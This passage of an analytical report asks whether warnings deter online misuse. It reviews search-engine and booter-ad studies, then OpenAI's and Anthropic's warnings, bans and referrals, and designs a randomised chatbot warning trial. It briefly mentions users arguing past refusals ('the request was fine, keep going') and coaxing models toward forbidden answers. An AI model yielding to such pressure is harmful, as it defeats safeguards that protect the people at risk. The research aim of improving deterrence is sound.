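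News can also disrupt such a comparison. In March 2025, Danish police arrested a former politician in connection with abuse material, and many Danes searched for news about the case. Umbach and colleagues think these people typically made only one search that Google's system classified as forbidden. This would have lowered the repeat rate in the comparison group and hidden part of the new message's effect for a couple of weeks. The episode also shows that the system counts some people reading about a crime as people seeking to commit one.

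The warning itself could also have changed the sample, which included only sessions with at least one forbidden search. If the new message had driven the most persistent users to another search engine, the remaining users would have been more casual, and the repeat rate would have fallen even if nobody had stopped making forbidden searches. The effect took about two weeks to become statistically significant and seemed to settle after about seven weeks, which is slower than one would expect if people simply read the message and stopped. A gradual change in who was searching could explain the delay, but so could noisy data or the Danish news.

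### Was it the warning or the block?

A warning often replaces what the user wanted. On Pornhub, a banned search leads to a warning page instead of a list of videos. A user whose search returns no videos has a good reason to give up even without reading the warning, so a blank page might have stopped many of the same people. To separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the block, Aylo would have had to block the search for everyone and show the warning to only some users.

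Google's study largely avoids this problem because Google filtered abuse material out of the results in both groups of countries throughout the study. Filtering therefore cannot explain why repeat searches fell more in one group than in the other. But the page layout changed along with the wording, and Umbach and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

The problem is greatest for Ahmia, the search engine for Tor sites whose 2025 experiment compared different warnings. Searches for abuse material on Ahmia fell by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024 while its total number of searches doubled, so their share of all searches fell by nearly four-fifths. Ó Ciardha and colleagues attribute the decline to Ahmia's interventions, but besides showing warnings, Ahmia also filtered out sites with abuse material and blocked sexual searches. A person who learned that Ahmia never returns such material would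 have no reason to keep searching there, regardless of the warning.

Much else could also have changed over the seven years. The growth in other searches suggests that Ahmia gained new users, who may have had different interests. People who wanted abuse material may also have learned code words that Ahmia did not detect. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline was due to warnings.

These cases matter for chatbots because models normally refuse forbidden requests they detect. If a company adds a warning and tightens its refusals in the same month, users may make fewer forbidden requests because they have learned that such requests fail. Researchers would then mistake the effect of the tighter refusals, a form of target hardening, for an effect of the warning.

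### Returning later or going elsewhere

A Google session can last from a few minutes to a whole day. If someone stops after a warning on Monday, that session therefore counts as a success even if they search again on Wednesday. The study does not track people across sessions, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted.

Pornhub's sessions are harder to interpret. A session lasts as long as a cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise a browser, and can cover weeks of visits. For people who kept their cookies, the 82% figure may mean they went a fairly long time without another forbidden search. But about 69% of the sessions lasted less than 24 hours, and private browsing starts a new session each time. Someone who made one forbidden search on each of five nights in a private window would count as five sessions with no further forbidden searches after the warning.

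Users can also be displaced by leaving the service and continuing the same conduct elsewhere. Umbach and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their data whether someone gave up or closed Google and opened the Tor browser. The Pornhub data are a little more reassuring. Users whose session began with a forbidden search made far fewer searches than other warned users but opened a similar number of videos. This suggests that many did not leave immediately, though they could have looked elsewhere at the same time.

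Tor users can easily switch search engines. Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, tested the 26 most popular Tor search engines in March 2023 and found that 21 returned abuse material. Ahmia's decline could therefore reflect a real fall in demand, or people switching to one of those 21.

Measuring the outcome independently of the service that shows the warning can reduce this problem. The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organised crime, tried to discourage people from buying denial-of-service attacks, which use a flood of traffic to knock a website or individual user offline. Services that sell these attacks are called booters. Glasgow City of Science and Innovation reports that the NCA bought Google adverts from late December 2017 to June 2018, aimed at young men in the UK who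 searched for booters. The adverts explained that the attacks were illegal.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, found that the number of attacks on UK targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on US targets kept rising. They used decoy computers that attackers tried to exploit to record the attacks, so the decoys could still detect an attack if a buyer was put off one booter and went to another. Collier and colleagues list advertising among the interventions that worked.

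The decoys would have missed buyers who switched to a different kind of attack. They also recorded the victims' locations rather than the buyers', so an attack by a British teenager on an American player would have counted as American. Because the agency ran one campaign in one country, anything else that discouraged attacks on British targets in the same six months could explain the result. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) examined seven later campaigns by European police forces, using a difference-in-differences design like Google's, and found no clear overall effect on the number of attacks. The British result may therefore have been partly a coincidence, or the adverts may have worked better in the UK than elsewhere.

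By comparison, arrests reduced attacks for only about two weeks, while an FBI operation that took down booter sites in late 2018 suppressed the market for months. Taking down a booter removes the opportunity even for determined buyers. Adverts can only persuade, but they can reach people before they buy their first attack, when they may be easier to discourage. Collins (2019), announcing the research for the University of Cambridge, describes targeted messages as a potentially potent way to prevent crime, but asks who should hold the police accountable for using them.

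### Acting on predicted risk

The warnings on Pornhub, Google and Ahmia all followed something a person had typed. In 2013, Chicago's police instead used a statistical model to rank people by their predicted risk of gun violence. Their Strategic Subject List named 426 people with the highest predicted risk, largely because arrest records connected them to homicide victims. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared these people with similar people who were not on the list.

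People on the list were not detectably more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Being on the list may have made arrest more likely.

Saunders and her colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects in unsolved cases, so the rise in arrests does not necessarily mean that the people listed committed more shootings. Those people may also have differed from the comparison group in ways that police records did not capture, since nobody had assigned them at random.

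The study is also a weak test of warnings because police commanders received little guidance about what to do with the list, so people on it did not reliably receive a warning, an offer of help or any other response. In the Sacramento trial, officers gave each offender a definite message, and offending fell. The two programmes differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that identifying high-risk people achieves little unless it leads to useful action.

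An AI company could repeat Chicago's mistake if it gave its staff a list of high-risk users without deciding how they should use it. Staff might look harder at those users' conversations, find more violations and close more accounts. The company could then conclude that its risk scores were accurate, even though staff had found more violations partly because they had looked harder.

### What people say would deter them

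Researchers can use surveys to ask about things missing from server records, such as why someone stopped or whether they looked elsewhere. Surveys are less reliable for predicting which warning will work.

In the earlier survey by Ó Ciardha, Ildeniz and Ruisch (2026), participants ranked warnings for search engines. The researchers classed participants as lower-risk or higher-risk based on their self-reported past conduct and sexual interests. According to Umbach and colleagues' summary, participants expected legal messages and messages about harm to children to deter further searches, and messages about relieving distress to encourage people to seek help.

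These opinions only partly match what people did in the experiments. On the decoy site GetFit, legal threats worked best, as participants would have expected, but the harm messages had smaller effects that were not statistically reliable. The clicks on Ahmia contradicted the predictions about seeking help.

The difference may partly reflect who was answering and when. Survey respondents can compare several messages calmly, while someone in the middle of a search sees only one and may barely read it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that messages about harm or the law may work by grabbing attention and interrupting the search. Survey respondents aren't searching when they rank messages, so the messages can't affect them in this way.

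Umbach and colleagues also describe earlier interviews in which people preferred a calm, hopeful tone to one based on fear and shame. But these people were already receiving therapy, and those who have decided to seek help may well prefer a kind message. People who have not made that decision may need a reason to stop. An AI company that tested its wording on ordinary customers would have the same problem, because few of them would resemble the users it most wanted to deter.

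Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 people who were looking for abuse material. Among those who had seen a warning, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. The second figure may include people who reflected on a warning and then continued. The survey reached people who were still looking for the material, so it would have missed anyone a warning had already stopped for good.

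In an earlier survey, Nurmi and colleagues collected 11,470 responses from people who had searched for abuse material on three Tor search engines. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 48.1% said they wanted to stop using it and 61.6% said they had already tried. These people were searching again when the survey reached them, so wanting or trying to stop had not been enough. Some may have exaggerated their wish to change, but others lacked support. Of those who had sought help, 73.9% said they had been unable to get it.

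An AI company would have even more reason to doubt its users' answers. Tor users can answer anonymously, but a flagged chatbot user surveyed by the company may suspect that the answers could affect their account, and say that the warning worked to be safe. An independent researcher could still use a survey to learn whether users understood the warning, felt insulted by it or moved to another chatbot, provided that the company never saw individual answers.

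## How AI companies warn flagged users, and what their records show

Most chatbot users log in, so a chatbot company can follow one account for months and see every request made after a warning. It could therefore answer questions that Google, Aylo and Ahmia could not. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for warning users and some counts of bans, appeals and police referrals, but neither appears to have published what users did after a warning.

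### How OpenAI finds and warns users

OpenAI looks for signs of violence and other violations with automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained staff then review the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. According to OpenAI, they decide whether the user broke the rules, the case needs closer review or it should be dismissed.

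OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, the conversation goes to a small team that can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the group doing this work is tiny and cannot keep up. If so, a warning that waits for a reviewer may arrive long after the conversation. The decoy experiments suggest that warnings work best at the moment of decision, so this delay could make a warning much less effective. An automatic warning arrives in time, but it is sent before anyone has checked whether the classifier misread the conversation.

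OpenAI uses both quick automated warnings and slower, more formal account warnings. On ChatGPT, automated tools may tell users that their content could violate the rules, and may stop them from sharing the chat. Account warnings can concern harmful content, attempts to get round safeguards, phishing or spam, or misuse of the keys that let software connect to OpenAI's models. Some set a deadline for fixing the problem, and OpenAI may close the account if the user misses it.

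A deadline makes most sense for a business customer, such as a developer whose app passes on forbidden requests from its users. The developer can install a filter, and OpenAI suggests its free classifier for this. Violations might then fall steeply, even though the people making the requests never saw a warning and didn't change their minds. In terms of routine activity theory, the warning would have prompted the developer to act as a place manager. Anthropic's warnings to business customers raise the same issue because they depend on violations across the whole account, which may serve thousands of people. Results from business accounts could therefore be a poor guide to how individuals respond.

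Users can appeal OpenAI's warnings as well as account suspensions and closures. The number of successful appeals against warnings would be useful evidence of how often OpenAI warns users by mistake, though people have less reason to contest a warning than the loss of an account.

The table summarises OpenAI's main responses in late 2026, including three that it announced that autumn: ended chats, the pauses that may follow them, and child-abuse warnings.

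| Response | Usual reason | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Block or on-screen warning | Automated tools detect problematic content | The user keeps access, but the model may not answer |
| Account warning | Activity may conflict with the rules | None, unless the notice adds a restriction |
| Ended chat | The user seems to be fixating on violence | The conversation ends |
| Temporary pause | ChatGPT has ended several such chats | The user loses access for a time |
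| Child-abuse warning | The user tries to find abuse material | OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours |
| Closure | The violation is serious, or violations continue | The user loses the account permanently |
| Police referral | Others face an imminent and credible risk | None by itself |

### Warnings that come with a pause

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT warnings for people who try to find sexual images of children. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the warning also explains the consequences of looking for such material. OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, but specialist support stays available. Repeated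 violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

Evidence from other services gives this design some support. The message appears during the attempt, as on the decoy websites, and it mentions consequences and offers help, as several of the Ahmia messages did. The pause also makes the threat more believable, since the user has just seen OpenAI act. If the certainty of a response matters more than its severity, a short pause after every detected attempt may deter more people than a rare permanent ban.

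However, it combines a warning with a suspension, so the effect of the message is hard to isolate. If a user made one forbidden request a day and ignored the warning, the pause alone would still remove one day's request. That would look like a reduction of 14% over one week, 7% over two weeks or 1% over twelve weeks. The two-week figure is nearly half of the combined effect on Pigg Party, where the message did not restrict access. If the user made up for the lost day afterwards, the pause would only have delayed the request.

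Removing the conversation makes misuse take more effort, even for a user who never reads the warning. Someone who has spent an hour coaxing the model towards a forbidden answer loses that work and has to start again.

Mistaken warnings could be particularly harmful here. A young person who tells ChatGPT about being abused may use some of the same words as someone looking for abuse material. A warning would then accuse a victim of a serious crime and cut off the conversation in which they had asked for help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, to produce guidance on such disclosures.

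OpenAI also released a new image classifier on 16 November. In a test on user-uploaded images, the company estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about the same number of abusive ones. For every 1,000 images the old tool flagged, the new one would flag 520, so the share of correct flags would be about 1.9 times as high. That fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The share itself can't be calculated from these figures, and could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 45% to 87%.

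Results from other companies that tested the classifier depend heavily on what was measured. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The rest may have included false positives, but also real violations that did not justify closing an account. Neither figure is an error rate for ChatGPT's new warnings, which respond to attempts to find abuse material and may rely on other tools.

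OpenAI has joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. Sharing signals could make it harder for a warned user to move to another participating service. A mistaken flag on one service could also do more harm, if it made other companies suspicious of the same person.

### Ending chats about violence

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced in a post, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seemed to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. The company said the new safeguards would start to appear within a few weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes the post in detail. OpenAI's help pages now include guidance for people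 whose chats it has ended.

A user can fixate on violence without breaking any rule, so this response comes closer to acting on predicted misuse than most of OpenAI's warnings do. The post did not define the warning signs, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was still working out how to recognise them reliably. In its April description of its safety work, the company recognises that people may discuss violence because they are writing fiction, following the news or feeling afraid. A frightened person whose chat ends abruptly might feel rejected, or might open another chat.

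Ending a chat can act as a warning even if the message is mild, because the user learns that the system detected something. But the first ended chat has little effect on the user. Someone determined to continue can start a new chat with different wording, and may learn what the system detects by doing so. The possibility of a pause gives users more reason to stop, if they know about it.

OpenAI announced several other changes in the same post:

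- ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including how attackers obtained their weapons, even if the information is available elsewhere.
- It will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats show signs of possible violence.
- It will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests they mean harm.

The second change resembles the unannounced filter in the earlier example, so it should reduce successful misuse but not necessarily attempts. If violent conversations become rarer in 2027, a before-and-after comparison will not show whether the ended chats, the pauses or the more cautious answers caused the drop. Constantin (2026) notes in *ChatGPT teen safety* that people can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to recognise warning signs.

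Alerting parents may make OpenAI's measures more effective for teenagers. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on similar alerts for pauses. Parents can supervise their children, so an alert to them should influence some teenagers more than a message from OpenAI alone. However, it could also encourage teenagers to use an account that their parents don't know about.

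OpenAI has started to warn potential victims as well. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) describes a warning for teenagers who try to upload private or sensitive images. Of ChatGPT's warnings, this is the most similar to Pigg Party's advice not to send pictures of yourself, and the Pigg Party results for women give some reason to expect the ChatGPT warning to work. But it covers only images sent to the chatbot, so it cannot stop a teenager from sending the same picture to an adult on another app.

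### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most serious known failure of OpenAI's account enforcement preceded a mass shooting in early 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account months earlier, according to *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police, because it saw too little evidence of an imminent threat.

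She then opened a second account. Mashable's *OpenAI says it will change ChatGPT safety protocols* (2026) reports that OpenAI already had a system for detecting repeat offenders, but it evidently did not stop her. Closing an account does not always end a person's access.

The case doesn't show that closing accounts is generally ineffective, or that a warning would have worked better. Users who give up after losing an account don't make the news, so the public hears mostly about failures. There is also no way to know whether the attack would have happened without ChatGPT.

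If a company closes the account of someone who may become violent, that person loses a tool, but the company can no longer monitor them unless it recognises them when they return. A warning lets the company keep checking the conversations for signs that the danger is growing, but the person also keeps the tool and may become more careful about what they type. For someone who might kill, continued monitoring is of little use unless the company is prepared to call the police in time.

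After the shooting, OpenAI said it would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of people who return after a ban and give priority to finding the most dangerous offenders. It also said ChatGPT would refer users who were distressed or pursuing forbidden conduct to local support. Families of the victims sued the company.

By April 2026, OpenAI was describing its criteria for police referrals as flexible. It said a conversation might reveal an imminent and credible risk even if the user never discussed the target, method and timing of an attack. It also said staff investigate the most worrying cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk.

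OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. The company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so it is unclear whether referrals rose after the shooting. It also gave no breakdown by outcome. Referrals could rise because more users are dangerous, detection has improved or OpenAI refers weaker cases. ChatGPT has so many users that, at two referrals a day, very few will ever be referred. A warning that mentions the police might still deter people who overestimate that risk.

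### What the published figures count

Anthropic publishes more about its enforcement. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals (about 3.5% of bans) and accepted 42,000 of them.

If Anthropic decided appeals correctly, these figures imply 42,000 mistaken bans if everyone it wrongly banned appealed, and about 1.2 million if unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones. The true number is probably between the two, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some of them will not bother. The range is too wide to be much use for judging Anthropic's accuracy, and it is even less useful for judging the accuracy of warnings, which a company can send on weaker evidence.

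A user suspended for only 24 hours has little reason to appeal, since the suspension may well end before anyone reviews the case. A company that judged its accuracy by appeals could therefore believe that its short suspensions were almost always justified.

Counts of banned accounts are also a poor measure of how many people misuse a service. Someone who opens ten accounts and loses them all counts ten times. Better detection and waves of automated sign-ups raise the figure too. If warnings persuaded many occasional offenders to stop, bans might fall, but they might still rise if the company began banning everyone who ignored a warning.

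OpenAI's reports on organised misuse describe individual cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), for example, describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. Its members wrote some prompts by hand and also used an automated chatbot to talk to victims. OpenAI banned the accounts. There is a good argument against warning groups like this, since a message to one account could alert everyone running the others.

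In another case in the same report, OpenAI's investigators searched public sources and found online activity that matched tactics a user had described to ChatGPT, including some aimed at Chinese dissidents. Investigators could use similar methods to check whether a warned user continued the misuse elsewhere, but these methods are slow and suit a few serious cases better than thousands of ordinary warnings.

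Other published results measure the model's behaviour. OpenAI tested a system that summarises safety-related context for ChatGPT to consider. With these summaries, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. These gains are useful, but they do not measure whether users stopped, tried again or went to another chatbot.

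Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a company used such summaries to decide whom to warn, a factual error about one conversation could affect how the company treated the user in later ones.

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples and what the company calls relevant data. Updates will follow every six months. The first report may give the numbers of ended chats, paused accounts and bans, which the October post did not. It can cover only a few weeks of the measures OpenAI announced in October and November, too short a time to show whether any effect lasts.

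The most useful addition would be the share of warned users who commit another recorded violation within a fixed time, such as 30 days. This would show how often users continue after a warning, and whether that differs between fraud, violence and other kinds of misuse. Without a control group, it could not show how many people the warning stopped, and Pornhub's 82% figure has the same limitation.

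### What users do after a refusal or warning

After a refusal, a user can stop, rephrase the request or return to it later. Chat logs record these actions, but each could mean several things.

| What the user does | If the user meant harm | If the user was innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Stops asking | Gives up, or finds the material elsewhere | Abandons a legitimate task |
| Rephrases | Tries to get round the refusal | Explains the purpose more clearly |
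| Returns later | Tries again, perhaps from a new account | Resumes the task after a mistaken refusal |

Rephrasing is especially ambiguous. In *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, users of the company's older o1 model complain about flagged prompts and suspended accounts. One user had told the model that the request was fine and to keep going. Another suggested that this phrase might have caused the problem.

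Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether those flags were mistaken, and a forum attracts people with complaints, so the discussion shows only that some users make such complaints. The suggestion is still plausible, because OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its safeguards as a reason for a warning, and an innocent user who argues with a refusal can look much like someone trying to bypass them. If this happens, a company that counted every further flag as continued misuse would underestimate how many real offenders its warnings had stopped.

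To interpret what happens after a refusal, researchers would need to read a sample of the conversations and judge what each user was trying to do. They would also need to separate the effect of a warning from that of a refusal, which was not possible with the Pornhub data.

Someone may already have run a relevant test. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI developed its child-abuse warnings with advice from Protect Children, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, Caoilte Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan, and that Scanlan independently evaluated "a trial of deterrent messages". The report does not name the service or give any results. Scanlan had previously evaluated the reThink chatbot on Pornhub and worked on the Ahmia experiment, so the phrase may refer to either. The reThink evaluation had no randomly assigned control group, and the Ahmia experiment compared warnings with one another. If the trial took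 place on ChatGPT, its results could be the first direct evidence about warnings on a chatbot, but OpenAI does not appear to have published them. As of December 2026, nobody has published a randomised test of account warnings on any AI service.

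## How a randomised warning trial on a chatbot would work

A chatbot company could run such a trial mostly with existing systems. In its transparency report for 2024, OpenAI describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends messages warning that the account could be closed. For a trial, the company would also randomise which flagged users get a message. It would be harder to choose messages that help show why a warning works, find enough users, and decide which users it is fair to leave unwarned.

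### Building the trial

Suppose a company whose chatbot has 100 million users wants to know whether warnings reduce fraud and spam. It gives every account a risk score and flags the highest-scoring 0.1%.

The company's researchers first ask how much a warning changes the share of newly flagged users who commit at least one recorded violation in the next 28 days. Recorded violations are an imperfect measure of misuse, but the company can count them the same way for everyone. Counting users instead of violations keeps one spammer with a script from dominating the results. It also avoids a bias from account closures, because a user who loses an account after one violation cannot commit another there and would look better behaved in a count of violations than someone who kept access. The number of violations per user is still worth reporting as a secondary outcome, since a warning might make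 people offend less often without stopping them.

A computer then assigns every account to a group at random, before the classifier scores any of them. CyberAgent used this order on Pigg Party. It prevents staff from steering users who concern them towards a warning, because the groups are set before anyone knows which users are high-risk. Assigning each account when it is first flagged would work equally well if software did it and staff could not overrule the result. Accounts that share a phone number or payment card should go into the same group, or one person might be warned on one account and not on another. Business accounts should be left out, because a message to one developer can change what happens to thousands of users.

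The company applies one flagging rule to all groups, with the same threshold and classifier version throughout. If it retrained the classifier during the trial, the new version would learn partly from behaviour that the warnings had changed. Each account enters the trial only once, at its first flag, so the message cannot influence who takes part. Reviewers who decide whether a user has violated the rules should not know the user's group.

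Follow-up of each account starts on the day it is flagged and lasts 28 days, with another count at 12 weeks to see whether any effect persists. The company must leave the control group unwarned until the last account has finished the trial. If enrolment takes four weeks, the whole trial lasts 16 weeks.

The researchers compare all flagged users assigned to a warning with all flagged users assigned to none, whether or not they read the warning. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose that a warning has no effect and that 10% of flagged users commit a violation with or without it. Of 20,000 people sent the warning, the 12,000 who read it are the more careful users, and 7% of them commit a violation, compared with 14.5% of the 8,000 who ignore it. Researchers who compared only the readers with the control group would report a 30% reduction, even though the warning had no effect.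 The analysis also includes people who stop using the service, but the researchers should report how many did so in each group.

Before assigning any users to groups, the researchers post their plan in a public registry. The plan lists the main outcome, the comparisons they will make and the subgroups they will examine, such as paid and free accounts. Otherwise, they could search through enough outcomes and subgroups to find a favourable result for almost any warning.

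### Five groups and two levels of refusal

A trial with one warning and one control group would show whether that warning works. To learn why, the company needs several messages that differ by one element at a time:

| Group | Message | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| No message | None | Nothing |
| Neutral notice | "Our rules forbid fraud and spam. You can read them here." | An interruption and a reminder of the rule |
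| Monitoring | The neutral notice, plus "We check conversations for violations." | A guardian |
| Suspension | The monitoring message, plus "We may suspend accounts that break the rules." | A penalty |
| Help | The neutral notice, plus "If someone is pressuring you to take part in a scam, you can get confidential advice here." | A way out |

Anything the company tells one group of users has to be true for every group. The company monitors all accounts equally and suspends them under the same rules, so the groups differ only in what users have been told.

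The researchers also divide each of the five groups in half at random. One half keeps the ordinary model, and the other half gets a model that refuses a wider range of borderline requests. Nobody is told about this change. In routine activity theory's terms, the messages alter what users believe about the guardian, and the stricter refusals make the target harder to exploit. The trial now has ten groups, and the researchers need to count attempts (forbidden requests) separately from successes (forbidden requests that the model fulfils).

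| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The neutral notice works as well as the longer messages | Users needed an interruption or a reminder, and mentioning a guardian adds little |
| The monitoring message beats the neutral notice | Routine activity theory, if a guardian works by making people feel watched |
| The suspension message beats the monitoring message | Deterrence theory, since the threat of a penalty has an effect of its own |
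| The help message beats the neutral notice | A change in what users want or feel able to do, which routine activity theory does not predict |
| Stricter refusals reduce successes but not attempts | Target hardening that users have not noticed |
| Stricter refusals reduce successes, but no message reduces attempts | Opportunity matters more than these reminders of risk |

Some of these results would have more than one explanation. The monitoring message might fail because being watched does not deter people, or because they already assumed that the company was watching. Researchers could give a random sample from each group a short anonymous survey asking whether they think anyone checks their conversations. If the message did not change users' answers, the trial would not have tested whether being watched deters them. The suspension message might add nothing because penalties matter less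 than the certainty of detection, or because users already expect a company to suspend spammers.

The neutral notice interrupts users and reminds them of a rule. If it also reduces violations it does not mention, such as harassment, the reminder cannot be the whole explanation.

The model's refusal rate also affects how much misuse a warning prevents. Suppose the ordinary model fulfils 40% of forbidden requests and a stricter one fulfils 10%, and a warning reduces forbidden requests from 1,000 to 850 in either case. Fulfilled requests then fall from 400 to 340 with the ordinary model and from 100 to 85 with the stricter one. Both are 15% reductions, but the warning prevents four times as many fulfilled requests with the ordinary model. The trial plan should state whether the researchers will compare percentages or absolute numbers, because the two could lead to opposite conclusions about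 whether warnings and refusals work well together.

### How many users the trial needs

The number of users depends on how common violations are and how small an effect the company wants to detect. If *p*₁ is the share of users who commit a violation without the warning and *p*₂ the share with it, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

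Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. Power is the probability that the trial will detect the effect if it is real.

Suppose that 10% of flagged users commit a violation without a warning, and that the company wants to detect a 15% relative reduction, to 8.5%. The formula gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0778) / 0.015² ≈ 5,850.

If only 0.5% of flagged users commit a violation, the same 15% relative reduction lowers the rate to 0.425%, and each group needs about 128,000 users. This is more than 20 times as many as in the earlier case because the control group has to include roughly 600 violators in both.

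Flagging the top 0.1% of 100 million users would give 100,000 accounts. That is more than enough for a simple trial at the 10% rate. At the 0.5% rate, the trial would need about 257,000 accounts across its two groups, and two groups of 50,000 could reliably detect only a reduction of about 24% or more.

Lowering the threshold to flag more people might not give the trial enough accounts. Flagging the top 0.3% would provide 300,000 accounts, but the added accounts would have lower scores. If they lowered the violation rate from 0.5% to 0.3%, the trial would need about 430,000 accounts. The company would do better to keep the threshold and either spend longer enrolling newly flagged users or follow each user for more than 28 days, so that more of them have time to commit a violation.

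The trial would assign 10,000 accounts to each of its ten combinations of message and refusal level. Pooling the two refusal levels gives 20,000 accounts for each message. The next table shows what a trial of this size can achieve.

| Comparison | Rates compared | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| One warning against no message | 10% and 8.5% | 5,850 |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction for four messages | 10% and 8.5% | 8,300 |
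| One warning that only half the recipients read | 10% and 9.25% | 24,000 |
| A message that works by 15% against one that works by 10% | 8.5% and 9% | 50,000 |
| One warning against no message, for a rare violation | 0.5% and 0.425% | 128,000 |

With 20,000 users for each message, the trial can show whether each one works. It probably cannot rank them, because the differences between messages are likely to be smaller than the difference between a message and no message. Comparing all five groups reliably would take about 250,000 accounts. A company with 100,000 accounts could drop some of the messages, or keep them all and learn more about whether warnings work than about why they work.

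The warning should appear in the conversation. If it is sent by email and half the users never open it, the trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect, as the third row shows.

It would also be hard to show that a warning works better with one level of refusal than the other. With 10,000 accounts in each combination, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.7 percentage points between the warning's effects at the two levels, which is larger than the 1.5-point effect the company is looking for.

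### When the company cannot withhold a warning

For some violations, leaving people unwarned for months would be unacceptable. In those cases, the company could delay the warning for a shorter time, study people near the threshold, or warn everyone and vary the wording.

In a staggered introduction, the company randomly assigns flagged users to receive the warning either immediately or 28 days later. Those who are waiting serve as the control group. This design measures the effect over those 28 days as well as the full trial would. After that, everyone has received the warning, so the design cannot show whether the effect lasts for 12 weeks. The company should stagger the warning by account rather than by country. With only a dozen countries, the early ones could easily differ from the late ones by chance, and a single news story could distort a country's figures, as one did in Denmark during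 Google's study.

A company that warns everyone above a threshold can estimate the effect without randomising, by comparing users just above the threshold with users just below it. This method is called regression discontinuity. Suppose the threshold is a score of 0.95, and the violation rate among unwarned users rises steadily with the score, on a trend that would reach 10% at the threshold. If the rate just above the threshold is only 8.5%, the warning probably caused the drop. With this method, the company still warns everyone it normally would.

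Comparing accounts just above and just below the 0.95 threshold works only if nothing else changes at that score. If accounts above it also get stricter refusals or closer monitoring, the comparison measures the combined effect of those measures and the warning. This design also needs many more users than a randomised trial, because only those near the threshold are informative, and it gives no direct evidence about users with the highest scores. It would be stronger if the company warned everyone above 0.97, nobody below 0.93, and a random selection of users in between, where it is least sure who needs a warning.

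A chatbot company could randomise the wording of the message it shows flagged users, as Ahmia did on seven days. It could improve on Ahmia's test by showing each account the same message every time and recording what the user did next. But because every flagged user would get a message, the trial could not show whether any of the messages is better than none.

Of the three, the staggered introduction is the best substitute for a full trial because it has a real control group. Randomised wording is the only one that suits violations where even a short delay would be wrong.

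### Who can go unwarned?

A control group is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the warning works and the people in the group lose nothing they would otherwise have had. Both conditions hold for most predicted flags, since a user who only resembles an offender would normally receive no warning.

Withholding warnings is harder to justify when a violation has been detected. OpenAI says its automated warnings are meant to give users "notice and education" about its terms. Someone in a control group could keep breaking a rule they did not know about and then lose their account without notice. To be fair to users, a trial on detected violations should send everyone in both groups a final warning before closing their account, even though this would make the groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

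The trial can also harm people outside it. If a warning would reduce the violation rate from 10% to 8.5%, withholding it from a control group of 20,000 users would lead about 300 more of them to commit a violation. With a control group of 8,300, the number would be about 125. The company should therefore make the control group no larger than necessary, and use one only where an extra violation would do limited damage.

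| Subject of the flag | Could a control group receive no message? |
|---|---|
| Academic cheating or unsolicited safety testing | Yes |
| Spam and fraud | Yes for predicted flags, if refusals and monitoring continue; otherwise, a short delay at most |
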